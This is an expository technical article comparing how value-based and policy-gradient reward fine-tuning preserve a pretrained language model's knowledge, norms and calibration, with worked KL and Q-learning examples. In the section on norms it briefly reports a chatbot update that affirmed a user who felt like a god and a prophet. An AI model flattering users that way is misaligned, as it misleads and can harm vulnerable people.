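# Value-based and policy-gradient fine-tuning: what each preserves of a pretrained model

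## What reward fine-tuning changes in a pretrained model

A large language model begins as a network trained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. Developers usually then train it to imitate example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. The last stage is reward fine-tuning, a form of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and developers score them and adjust the network to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores, called rewards, come from a second model trained on human preferences or from an automatic check, such as a unit test for code. The base model is the model just before reward fine-tuning, so it has often already been through supervised fine-tuning.

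Reinforcement learning has two main families of methods. A policy-gradient method adjusts the model's output probabilities directly. A value-based method learns to estimate how much reward each possible action will lead to, then uses those estimates to choose actions. Nearly all large language models are tuned with policy gradients. Whether value-based training would erase more of the base model is an open question.

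### Text generation as a decision process

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a rule that leads from one state to the next, and rewards. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) describes the usual way to apply this to language. The state is the prompt together with every token generated so far, the action is the next token, and the new state is the old text with that token appended. The reward is zero until the model emits its end-of-sequence token, at which point the whole response receives its score. All the randomness therefore comes from the model's choice of tokens, as Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*. The model chooses each token from a vocabulary that, by their figures, typically contains 32,000 to 150,000 tokens.

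Suppose a user asks a base model whether 91 is prime and wants a one-word answer. The model might give "No" a probability of 0.6 and "Yes" 0.4, and these probabilities are its policy in that state. Let the reward be 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. "No" is correct because 91 = 7 × 13. The Q-function, Q(s,a), is the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on, so it is 1 for "No" and 0 for "Yes". The state value, V(s), is the average of Q(s,a) weighted by the policy's probabilities, which is 0.6 here. For a long answer, Q is harder to work out and a network has to estimate it, because the expected reward after the first token of a proof depends on all the tokens that follow.

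Training data are on-policy when the current version of the model produced them, and off-policy when they come from an older version or a different source. For example, the data are on-policy if the model answers the question about 91 a hundred times and trains on those answers, but off-policy if it trains on another model's answers. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes a looser usage in preference tuning, where outputs sampled from the model being tuned before tuning began also count as on-policy.

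Whether a method is value-based and whether it learns from off-policy data are separate choices. Q-learning and SARSA are both value-based, but Q-learning estimates the value of acting optimally, whatever policy produced the data, while SARSA estimates the value of the policy that is actually acting, including its exploratory actions. Yang and colleagues describe a textbook task in which an agent must walk past a cliff. Q-learning learns the short path along the edge, and SARSA learns a longer, safer one. Policy gradients can also use older data if training reweights each sample by how likely the current policy was to produce it. So when a value-based method forgets more than a policy gradient in an experiment, the source of the data could also explain the difference.

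The remaining tool is Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, and the result depends on whose outputs the average runs over:

- Forward KL averages over the base model's outputs: KL(π_base‖π) = Σ π_base · log(π_base/π).
- Reverse KL averages over the fine-tuned model's outputs: KL(π‖π_base) = Σ π · log(π/π_base).

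If training raises the probability of the answer "No" from 0.6 to 0.9, forward KL is 0.31 and reverse KL is 0.23. If training continues until "Yes" has probability zero, forward KL becomes infinite because the base model gave that answer a probability of 0.4, while reverse KL reaches only 0.51. Reverse KL grows large when the fine-tuned model settles on an answer that the base model almost never gave. If the fine-tuned model always gives an answer that had a one-in-a-million chance under the base model, reverse KL is 13.8.

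### Reward minus a penalty for moving away

Much of the theory starts from a single objective, the expected reward minus β times the reverse KL to the base model:

J(π) = E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π‖π_base)

Here x is the prompt, y the full response and β a number that the developer sets. A base model used in this way is also called the reference model. The objective has an exact optimum, which Lambert derives in a few lines. Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of log(π/π_base) − r/β over the model's own responses. The next step folds the reward into the base model's probabilities, as π_base · exp(r/β), and divides by a constant Z(x) so that they sum to one. The expression is now the KL divergence between π and this new distribution, minus log Z(x), which no choice of π can alter. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions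 coincide. The best policy is therefore

π*(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

Lambert calls this the "reward-tilted reference" in *Lecture 10* of his post-training course. When β is very large, the exponential is close to 1 for every response and the model barely changes. As β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the highest-scoring response that the base model could produce. In the example of 91, the optimum gives "No" a probability of 0.62 at β = 10, 0.80 at β = 1 and more than 0.999 at β = 0.1. Rare responses are more sensitive to β. If a response with a base probability of one in a million is the only one that earns the reward of 1, the optimum gives it a probability of about 2% at β = 0.1 and over 99% at β = 0.05. A response with a base probability of exactly zero stays at zero for every positive β.

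Without a KL penalty, the objective does not depend on the base model. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak and Perez (2022) argue that maximising reward alone must collapse the model into a degenerate distribution. They show that with the penalty, the optimum is a Bayesian update in which the base model is the prior and the reward is the evidence.

Practitioners have nonetheless moved away from the KL penalty. According to Lambert, the recipes for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 omit it. For TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, he and his colleagues found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they settled on β = 0. A run at β = 0 can also finish without collapsing. Lambert shows one with a seven-billion-parameter model in which KL rose and then fluctuated over about a million episodes while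 the reward increased. Unpenalised training ends in the collapse that Korbak and Perez describe if nothing stops it. How close a real run stays to its base model therefore depends on the training procedure, which is where the choice between policy gradients and action values could matter most.

### What training can erase

A disposition is a stable tendency of a model, such as what it answers, what it refuses and how confident it sounds. Reward fine-tuning can damage three kinds of disposition, and researchers measure each differently.

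To measure changes in knowledge and skills, researchers run the same benchmarks before and after training and compare the scores. Common benchmarks include MMLU for multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, GSM8K for school mathematics and HumanEval for programming. Researchers can check the model's written answer for a match, or check whether the model gives the correct option a higher probability than the wrong ones. The choice matters because a lower score on written answers may mean that the model has lost a fact, or only that it has stopped using the format the grader looks for. Lambert warns that changing the prompt format alone can take a score from 60% to almost nothing.

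Norms cover refusals, honesty and style. Researchers usually measure them by how often the model refuses harmful requests, refuses harmless ones by mistake, and gives up a correct answer because the user disagrees. Another language model often does the grading. Norms can shift while benchmark scores hold steady. Lambert's example is the GPT-4o update of April 2025, after which the chatbot affirmed a user who reported feeling like a god and a prophet. A change in norms is not always a loss, since developers have deliberately trained models to refuse less. A study therefore has to separate the changes that the reward targeted from side effects.

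A model is well calibrated if the confidence it expresses matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. A common measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each group. The confidence can come from the token probabilities or from what the model states in words, and the two may differ.

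Rewarding correct answers can harm a model's calibration, whichever algorithm is used. For example, if a model cannot tell a set of yes-or-no questions apart, and "No" is right for 60% of them, a calibrated model gives "No" a probability of 0.6. The policy that earns the most reward gives "No" a probability of 1, although it is still right only 60% of the time.

### The case for expecting more erasure, and a first doubt

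Policy-gradient methods, commonly PPO and GRPO, raise the probability of sampled outputs that scored better than average. An output with a base probability of one in a million appears about once in a million samples, and training can't reward it until it appears. Training therefore mostly reweights things the model already does. Researchers dispute how strictly this holds. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes one study in which every reasoning path of the reward-trained models was already within the base model's range, and another in which longer training produced entirely new ones.

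A plain Q-function has no term for the probability the base model gave an action. It can learn from off-policy data that a token leads to high reward even if the base model almost never produced it, and a greedy policy, which always takes the highest-valued action, then switches to that token at once. Errors make this worse because, with tens of thousands of candidates at each step, some untried token may be overestimated by accident, and taking the maximum favours such errors. Liu and colleagues describe the resulting upward bias in Q-learning. If this leads the model to produce text far from what it normally produces, its knowledge, norms and calibration could all suffer. This is an inference from the update rules, though, and it concerns what a single step allows; a policy gradient can also move the model far from its starting point over many small steps.

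There is an early reason to doubt the hypothesis: developers can tie a value-based method to the base model too. The formula for the optimum does not mention an algorithm. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, write the same penalised problem token by token:

Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + β · log π_base(a|s) + V*(s′)

where s′ is the next state, and V* is zero once the response has ended. The base model's opinion is now part of the action value. A token with a base probability of one in a million starts with a handicap of 13.8β, which at β = 0.1 is more than the whole reward of 1. *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (2024) builds a training method for language models on an objective of this kind, with the initial model as the reference. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that the raw scores from which any language model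 computes its token probabilities are the optimal Q-function for some reward, so the two families are closer relatives than their names suggest.

*Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) trained a small recurrent network on melodies from 30,000 songs, then fine-tuned it with rewards for following rules of music theory. It compared three value-based methods that tied the model to the original network with one that used only the rewards. Without the tie, the melodies drifted until the original network assigned their notes an average log-probability of −3.65, about the value for a uniform random choice among its 38 actions. All three tied versions stayed closer to the original network over three million training steps, and two of them also followed most of the rules better than it did.

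The version that stayed closest to the original network by this measure played 28.7% of its notes out of key, against 0.1% for the original, even though the reward favoured staying in key. A model's output can therefore remain likely on average under the base model while losing a particular norm. Jaques and colleagues did not include a policy-gradient version in the comparison, so their experiment shows that the tie to the original network matters, but not whether value-based or policy-gradient fine-tuning preserves more.

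### Why the evidence is thin

That gap is typical. Liu and colleagues attribute the scarcity of value-based training for language models to the immense number of possible outputs, which they consider infeasible to evaluate one by one. The objection is weaker at the level of single tokens, and Yang and colleagues, writing nine months later, list half a dozen methods that estimate token-level values. They attribute the scarcity more to convenience. A language model is already a policy, so a policy gradient applies to it directly, whereas a Q-function needs extra design. Sampling many answers to the same prompt also takes little compute, and the average of their scores replaces the separate value network that other fields of reinforcement learning train.

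Few value-based studies exist, and most were not designed to measure what the model retains. Yang and colleagues list their advantages as better use of data, more stable training and guarantees of convergence, but do not include retention of the base model's abilities. Some of the methods retrain the language model itself. Others freeze its weights and steer its output with a second network, so the old knowledge is still in the weights even if the output no longer shows it. Yang and colleagues say that the choice of method currently rests on informal heuristics, and they ask for systematic comparisons across tasks, reward structures and model sizes. To determine whether fine-tuning erases abilities, such a comparison would also have to start value-based and policy-gradient methods from the same base model, use the same data and the same β, and train both to the same reward before measuring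 what was lost.

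## How policy-gradient updates move the base model's probabilities

A plain policy gradient changes an answer's score in proportion to how often the model already gives that answer. A short calculation shows this for a single prompt with a fixed list of possible answers.

### The update for one prompt

Suppose the model has one adjustable score θ_i for each answer i, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

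π_i = exp(θ_i) / Σ_j exp(θ_j)

If answer i earns the reward r_i, the average reward is J = Σ_j π_j r_j. A small increase in θ_i raises π_i at the rate π_i(1 − π_i) and lowers every other π_j at the rate π_i π_j. Multiplying each change by the reward for that answer and adding them up gives

∂J/∂θ_i = π_i r_i − π_i Σ_j π_j r_j = π_i (r_i − J)

Each training step adds this quantity, times a learning rate, to θ_i. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) analyses this rule. In the example of whether 91 is prime, J is 0.6, so the gradient is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for "No" and −0.24 for "Yes".

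A real model has too many possible answers to list, so REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, estimates the gradient from samples. It draws an answer, scores it, and raises its log-probability in proportion to the reward. Most implementations first subtract a baseline from the reward, such as the average reward, which reduces the noise without changing the expected update. Answers that score below average then lose probability. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) calls this effect a negative gradient.

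Policy-gradient training can reward only the answers it samples. With 64 samples per prompt, a one-in-a-million answer appears in about one batch out of 15,600. Until then, its probability changes only through updates on other answers. Because probabilities sum to one, it falls when training rewards another answer and rises when training penalises a wrong one, although most of the freed probability goes to answers that were already likely. Answers also share the network's weights, so rewarding one can raise the probability of a similar one that was never sampled.

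If all answers earn the same reward, r_i = J for each and the expected update is zero. Once a model is always right, a pass-or-fail reward therefore stops shifting probability, on average, from one correct answer to another.

A rare good answer also grows slowly, even with exact gradients. With one right answer, one wrong answer, and the learning rate of 0.4 that Mei and colleagues use, a right answer that starts at 10% passes 50% after about 18 steps, while one that starts at one in a million needs about 1.25 million steps. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) describes tasks with many successive decisions in which the softmax policy gradient takes exponential time or longer, because the best action's probability is close to zero.

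With graded rewards, the best answer can lose probability while the average reward rises. This happens when a fairly good answer is more common, so its score climbs faster and it takes a growing share of the total probability. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, construct a one-prompt example in which the base model gives the best answer at least one time in six. REINFORCE with exact gradients first drives that answer's probability close to zero, then needs an exponentially long time to recover it. They deliberately built this example as a worst case, but they expect the effect to persist in practice. The effect cannot occur with exact gradients if rewards are only 0 or 1, because the average reward J is then the total probability of the correct answers.

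### What PPO and GRPO change

Generating answers takes a lot of compute, so practical methods often take several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, the samples come from a slightly outdated policy, π_old. Training corrects for this by weighting each sampled answer y by the ratio ρ = π(y)/π_old(y). *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) explains that these weights can make training unstable when the two policies diverge, which is why many methods clip or normalise them.

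PPO, short for proximal policy optimisation, clips the ratio. For each sampled answer it maximises

min(ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)

where clip(·) limits ρ to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. The advantage A is the reward minus a baseline, which PPO usually takes from a second network that estimates the state value V(s). PPO therefore learns a value function too, but uses it only to judge the sampled answers, not to choose new ones.

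With a clipping parameter of ε = 0.2, a good answer stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen 20% since the batch was sampled. In one round, an answer at 50% can reach about 60%, while an answer at one in a million can reach only 1.2 in a million. At this rate, the rare answer would have to be sampled in each of at least 72 rounds to reach 50%. Probabilities can exceed this limit because updates to other answers also change them. Language-model implementations also often clip each token separately, which allows a long answer's probability to change by much more.

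PPO also measures the probability ratio against the latest π_old, not the base model, so many small rounds can add up to a large move away from the base model. In the analysis by Huang and colleagues, clipping limits the sampling noise caused by large importance weights, while a KL penalty determines the intended size of each round's move.

GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation, has no value network. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If all 64 answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. If exactly one is right, its advantage is 7.9, and each wrong answer gets −0.13. Without the division, the right answer's advantage would be 0.98. Dividing therefore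 gives this rare success about eight times as much weight, but does not make it more likely to be sampled in the first place.

GRPO gives all correct answers in a group the same advantage. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) point out in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that it therefore does not reward one way of dividing the model's probability among those answers over another.

### The closest correct policy

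In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning in their experiments. Their theoretical explanation, which covers rewards of 0 and 1, starts from a lemma about filtering. Sampling answers from a policy π and discarding the wrong ones produces a distribution closer to π in reverse KL than any other distribution that contains only correct answers.

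The proof takes one line. Let S be the set of correct answers, q any distribution over S, and π(·|S) the policy's own distribution after filtering. Then

KL(q‖π) = KL(q‖π(·|S)) − log π(S)

The last term does not depend on q, and the first term on the right is zero only if q equals the filtered distribution. Suppose a base model gives the correct answer A with probability 30%, another correct answer B with 10%, and a wrong answer with 60%. Filtering out the wrong answers raises A to 75% and B to 25%, and the resulting distribution has a KL divergence of 0.92 from the base model. The divergence would be 1.20 if the model always answered A and 2.30 if it always answered B.

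Their theorem extends this to training. Among the fully correct policies the model can represent, policy gradient converges to the one closest to the starting policy. In the example, that policy would again have probabilities of 75% and 25%.

The proof in Shenfeld and colleagues' appendix covers a more idealised procedure, which alternates between filtering the current policy's answers and fitting the model to the filtered distribution. A policy-gradient update takes only one small gradient step on that fitting problem before training samples new answers. The convergence result requires every fit to be exact, or the total fitting error over all rounds to be finite. It also requires the policies to form an exponential family, a mathematically convenient class to which, as they acknowledge, neural networks do not generally belong. Two further conditions conflict if read literally, because every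 policy must give every answer some probability and at least one policy must never be wrong, so the result makes sense only as a statement about a limit.

The plain softmax update does not meet the condition on errors. After each step, the fitting error is at least −log J, which is roughly the model's remaining error rate once that rate is small. Mei and colleagues prove that the shortfall in reward shrinks no faster than 1/t after t steps. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the total fitting error does too. The proof that requires this condition therefore applies to a loop that filters and refits almost completely each time, but not to an ordinary policy gradient with a fixed learning rate.

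### Two equally correct answers

Following A and B through training shows where the plain update ends up instead. Both earn a reward of 1, and under a softmax the logarithm of π_A/π_B is simply θ_A − θ_B. Subtracting one update from the other gives its growth rate, in units of the learning rate:

d/dt log(π_A/π_B) = π_A(1 − J) − π_B(1 − J) = (π_A − π_B)(1 − J)

As long as the model still makes mistakes and A is more likely than B, A's lead grows, even though both earn the same reward. In the example, when the model reaches 99% accuracy, A has a probability of 95% and B only 4%, so their ratio has risen from 3 to 24.

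With further training, the plain policy gradient converges to A alone, not to the 75–25 split in the theorem. Under exact gradients taken in very small steps, exp(−θ_B) and exp(−θ_A) fall at the same rate, so the difference exp(−θ_B) − exp(−θ_A) stays constant. For accuracy to approach 100%, θ_A must grow without limit. As it does, exp(−θ_A) goes to zero and exp(−θ_B) approaches a fixed positive value, so B's score levels off while A's keeps rising.

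Lochab and colleagues derive a similar growth rate for GRPO and describe the divergence as accelerating, but their formula treats the advantage of a correct answer as constant. In GRPO that advantage shrinks as accuracy rises, just as the factor 1 − J does here, so the ratio changes more and more slowly near perfect accuracy. They also identify sampling noise as a second cause of divergence. Even if two correct answers start equally likely, a finite batch will usually contain more of one than the other, and the update favours the more frequent one. When they tested GRPO on a small softmax policy with three correct outputs that started equally likely, the policy collapsed onto an arbitrary one of them.

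Concentrating probability can be useful if a model has only one attempt at each question. Tajwar and colleagues consider it an advantage that on-policy reinforcement learning quickly concentrates probability on some of the high-reward answers, while supervised training is meant to raise the probability of all of them. The loss of variety in real models has to be measured separately, on networks that share weights between answers.

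The crowding out comes from the factor π_i in the update, and the natural policy gradient removes that factor. It rescales each step by how strongly the scores affect the output distribution, so that θ_i changes in proportion to r_i − J. Equally rewarded answers then receive equal updates and keep their ratio. For a softmax with a separate score for each answer, this is the same as a method called mirror descent. Huang and colleagues give the exact policy after t steps of size η:

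π_t(y) ∝ π_base(y) · exp(tη · r(y))

As training continues, A and B approach 75% and 25%, so the natural policy gradient converges to the closest fully correct policy. At every step t, the policy is also the optimum of the KL-penalised objective with β = 1/(tη), even though training uses no penalty, so stopping earlier has the same effect as using a stronger penalty.

The natural gradient also raises rare answers much faster. If the only correct answer starts at a probability of one in a million, it reaches 50% when tη is 13.8 with the natural gradient and about 500,000 with the plain gradient. The slow growth of rare answers therefore comes from the plain gradient's update rule. A method can preserve the proportions among correct answers and still quickly raise the probability of an answer that the base model almost never gave.

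PPO and GRPO on a large network match neither rule exactly. Huang and colleagues show that training can approximate mirror descent if it adds a KL penalty towards a reference policy and regularly resets that reference to the latest policy. They include the methods used to train Kimi K1.5 and K2 in this family. If each round of training comes close enough to its target, the model at every stage gives a best answer at least half as often as the base model did for most prompts. Their complete guarantees, which also cover the resources training requires, apply mostly to simplified models with fixed internal features.

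### How close is "close"?

In the example, the plain policy gradient stays fairly close to the base model as measured by reverse KL. At 99% accuracy its divergence is 1.02, while the smallest possible at that accuracy is 0.86. Supervised training on examples that all contain answer B would end near 2.30. A policy gradient starts from what the model already does, so it tends to settle on a correct answer that was already common.

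The difference between filtering and collapsing onto one answer is larger when many correct answers share the probability. If 400 correct answers start at 0.1% each, filtering still gives a KL divergence of only 0.92 nats from the base model, but collapsing onto one of them gives 6.9. The divergence also depends on how probable the correct answers were under the base model. If a prompt's only correct answer had a probability of one in a million, any method that reached full accuracy, whether policy-gradient, value-based or supervised, would end at the same distribution for that prompt, far from the base model's.

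The theorem also covers only the prompts used in training. A network uses the same weights to answer a mathematics problem and to refuse a harmful request, so a small change on the first kind of prompt does not guarantee a small change on the second. The experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues examine whether small changes on one accompany small changes on the other.

### What the KL penalty adds

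With a KL penalty, the reward in the update becomes

r_i − β · log(π_i/π_base,i)

The penalty depends on the model's weights, which adds an extra term to the gradient. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) shows that this term averages to zero, so an ordinary policy gradient with the modified reward is enough.

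The modified reward counteracts the crowding out. When A has risen to 95% and B has fallen to 4%, B's modified reward is 0.21 higher than A's at β = 0.1. At the optimum, the two answers return to their original 3-to-1 ratio. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) proves that a correct answer's gain in probability is proportional to its probability under the base model. In the example, A gains 45 percentage points and B gains 15 when β is small. The paper treats this as a bias towards common answers, but these unequal gains also preserve the ratios between correct answers.

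The penalty also changes the goal of training to bringing the model as close as possible, in reverse KL, to the reward-tilted base model. Korbak and Perez interpret this target as a Bayesian posterior. Fitting a manageable distribution to a posterior by minimising reverse KL is a standard technique called variational inference. On the question about 91, a reward of 1 multiplies the odds of "No" by e^(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. A smaller β thus makes the reward count as stronger evidence, so a wrong reward also shifts the odds further in the wrong direction.

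If one answer scores higher than all others, the optimum without the penalty is the collapse that Korbak and Perez describe. A preference model usually scores one answer above the rest. A pass-or-fail reward often gives several correct answers the same score, and Lochab and colleagues prove that every distribution over the correct answers is then optimal. For example, if A and B are both correct, a 75–25 split between them earns the same average reward as always answering A. The objective then does not force a collapse, and the outcome depends on the update rule and sampling noise.

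The Bayesian reading describes the optimum, not the path training takes to reach it. In the worst-case example by Huang and colleagues, the best answer still becomes exponentially rare when training penalizes moving away from the base model. A penalty weak enough to allow nearly full reward has little effect until the best answer has lost most of its probability, and the factor π_i then makes recovery slow. A stronger penalty prevents this loss but keeps the model from reaching a high reward. Regularly resetting the reference to the latest policy avoids both problems in their analysis, but the penalty then no longer limits the total distance from the base model.

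## How a value function becomes a policy, and how far greedy choice can move

Q-learning estimates Q-values, and a separate rule turns them into a policy. How much of the base model that policy preserves depends on the rule and on how accurate the Q-values are for actions the model has rarely taken.

### The Q-learning update

Each piece of training data records a state s, an action a, the reward r that followed and the next state s′. Q-learning first computes a target:

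y = r + γ · max_a′ Q(s′,a′)

This Bellman target is the reward just received plus the estimated value of the best action in the next state. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The update then moves the old estimate part of the way towards the target:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α · (y − Q(s,a))

With a step size α of 0.5 and a target of 0.8, an estimate of 0.4 moves to 0.6. The last token of an answer has no next state, so its target is the answer's score. The target for each earlier token comes from the estimates for the token after it, which researchers call bootstrapping. Repeated updates therefore carry the score back to earlier tokens.

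When a neural network estimates the values, updating its weights also changes its training targets. DQN, the deep Q-network that learned Atari games from screen images, therefore computes the targets with a second copy of the network. The weights of this target network stay fixed until they are replaced with the latest ones. DQN also stores past moves and trains on random samples of them, so much of its data comes from older versions of the policy. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, report that both techniques dramatically improve performance.

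Unlike the softmax policy gradient, the Q-learning update is not scaled by the answer's current probability. The policy gradient took about 1.25 million steps to bring a one-in-a-million right answer past 50%. Suppose Q-learning stores one value for that answer and one for the wrong answer, starts both at zero and uses a learning rate of α = 0.4. A single example of the right answer raises its value to 0.4, and a policy that always picks the answer with the highest value then switches to it.

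A model that trains only on its own samples would still almost never produce that example, so a sudden jump requires data from another source, random exploration or an error in the estimates.

### Three rules for choosing an action

There are three common ways to turn Q-values into a policy:

- The greedy policy always takes the action with the highest Q(s,a).
- The Boltzmann policy samples each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/τ), where a lower temperature τ favours high values more strongly.
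- The base-weighted Boltzmann policy samples each action with probability proportional to π_base(a|s) · exp(Q(s,a)/β).

Only the base-weighted formula contains the base model. It is the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, with Q-values in place of the reward. *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (Schulman, Chen and Abbeel, 2017) derives it for any reference policy. If the reference is a uniform random choice, the formula becomes the plain Boltzmann policy, which therefore stays close to uniform random choice rather than to the base model. If two tokens out of 50,000 are worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, a temperature of 0.2 gives the two good tokens a combined probability of only 0.6%. Raising this to 99% would take a temperature of about 0.07. The base-weighted policy avoids this problem because the base model already gives most of the vocabulary very little probability.

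Base weighting can also replace the maximum in the Bellman target. Schulman and colleagues use a soft maximum as the value of the next state:

V(s′) = β · log Σ_a′ π_base(a′|s′) · exp(Q(s′,a′)/β)

Each action now counts in proportion to how often the base model takes it, so a high estimate for a very rare token has little effect on the target. As β approaches zero, the expression approaches the ordinary maximum over all actions the base model could take.

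The base model can also affect the policy without appearing in the policy formula. Rafailov and colleagues include β · log π_base in the Q-function, so a plain Boltzmann policy with temperature β gives the base-weighted result.

Schulman and colleagues also prove that the two families can produce the same update. When a Q-function trains on samples from its own base-weighted policy, the gradient of its squared error is the sum of two terms. One is the policy gradient for reward minus the KL penalty, up to a constant factor, and the other fits the state value. A policy-gradient method with a learned baseline makes the same kind of update. On Atari games, their Q-learning method closely matched the learning behaviour of A3C, a policy-gradient method. The equivalence requires on-policy data, so it does not cover a Q-function that learns from a fixed dataset or one used to choose actions greedily.

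### One prompt under each rule

In the earlier example, the base model gives a wrong answer W with probability 0.6 and two correct answers, A and B, with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1. Correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0. The table compares the three rules with the plain softmax policy gradient.

| Policy | A | B | W | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
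| Base-weighted Boltzmann, β = 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.86 | 2.09 |
| Softmax policy gradient, stopped at 99% correct | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 1.02 | 2.20 |
| Plain Boltzmann, τ = 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.003 | 1.04 | 2.80 |
| Greedy, with B overestimated by 0.01 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.30 | infinite |

The base-weighted policy keeps A three times as likely as B. The plain Boltzmann policy removes the base model's preference for A and the policy gradient increases it, yet both have almost the same reverse KL.

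With exact values, A and B tie, so the greedy policy could choose either. An error of 0.01 in B's favor gives B all the probability under the greedy policy. The same error raises B's probability only from 24.7% to 25.7% under the base-weighted policy, and from 49.8% to 51.1% under the plain Boltzmann policy.

The forward KL from the base model to a greedy policy is infinite unless the base model already gave the chosen token a probability of 1. An infinite value is weak evidence of lost knowledge, because always picking the most likely token from an unmodified base model also produces one, and returning to sampling restores the original distribution.

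We now add a nonsense answer X with a base probability of one in a million and a true value of 0, which the Q-function wrongly estimates at 1.02. The greedy policy always answers X, so its accuracy falls to zero and its reverse KL rises to 13.8. The plain Boltzmann policy answers X 35% of the time and has a reverse KL of 4.9. The base-weighted policy answers X less than three times in a million. X would reach 50% under the base-weighted policy only if its estimated value were about 3.6, more than three times the largest possible reward.

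That protection depends on β. At β = 0.01, an estimate of 1.13 is enough to give X half the probability. A developer who lowers β to get more reward also makes the model more sensitive to errors in the Q-function.

### Why the maximum favours rare actions

The nonsense answer is an extreme case, but taking the maximum tends to produce errors of this kind. Suppose every action in a state is worth the same, and each estimate is off by a uniformly random amount between −1 and 1. Van Hasselt and colleagues show that the highest of m estimates then exceeds the true value by (m − 1)/(m + 1) on average. The excess is 0.33 with two actions, 0.82 with ten and almost exactly 1 with 50,000. If the errors are normally distributed, the excess keeps growing with the number of actions, from about 1.5 standard deviations with ten to about 4.2 with 50,000. Both calculations assume independent errors, but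 a network's errors for similar tokens are usually related, so the bias in practice may be smaller.

Overestimating every action's value by the same amount would do no harm, because the actions' ranking would stay the same. Real errors differ between actions and states, and bootstrapping carries them into the estimates for earlier states. Van Hasselt and colleagues compared DQN's value estimates on six Atari games with the rewards its policies actually collected and found that the estimates were consistently too high. In two games with extreme overestimation, scores dropped as the overestimation began.

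Double Q-learning reduces the bias by choosing the best next action with one Q-function and reading its value from another. The target is then inflated only if both functions overestimate the same action. Van Hasselt and colleagues' Double DQN reads the value from the target network, which is a delayed copy of the main network, so the two tend to share errors. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) reports that some overestimation remains in Double DQN. Training two Q-functions reduced it further, and this method outperformed Double DQN on 47 of 57 Atari games.

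Double Q-learning corrects the target, but a greedy policy still chooses the action with the highest estimate. Base weighting helps with both the target and the choice of action. If the estimate for X rises to 2, the ordinary maximum for that state rises from 1 to 2, while the soft maximum at β = 0.2 rises by less than 0.0001.

An agent that can act on its value estimates often corrects them, because it tries the overestimated action and sees a worse result than it predicted. An agent trained offline, on a fixed dataset, can't test its estimates this way. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how errors on unseen actions accumulate and drive the policy towards actions with falsely high values.

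Language data make this worse. A long passage usually occurs only once in a dataset, so the data contain the outcome of only one next token, and the network has to extrapolate the values of tens of thousands of others. If the base model generated the data, the tokens without examples are mostly ones to which it assigns low probability. The least reliable estimates are therefore for the tokens that would take the model furthest from its usual output. After one such token, the text may be unlike anything in the data, which makes the next estimates less reliable too.

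Policy-gradient methods that use a learned value function can suffer from related errors. *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) traces a collapse of PPO in Four Rooms, a small grid world, to overestimated values in rarely visited areas. The policy learned to avoid these areas, so it never gathered the data that would have corrected the estimates. Waiting for the value estimates to settle before each policy update prevented the collapse. GRPO has no value network, so it cannot fail in this way.

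### Cautious values from fixed data

Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, lowers the values of actions that the data do not support. It adds a penalty to the usual squared error:

λ · (average Q over a broad set of actions − average Q over the actions in the data)

The broad set can include random actions and samples from the current policy. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), practical versions often fix the weight λ between 1 and 10, or adjust it automatically to keep a chosen gap between the two averages. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that the penalty mainly affects unseen actions because the squared error keeps pulling the values of actions in the data back towards their targets, while actions that never occur have no targets.

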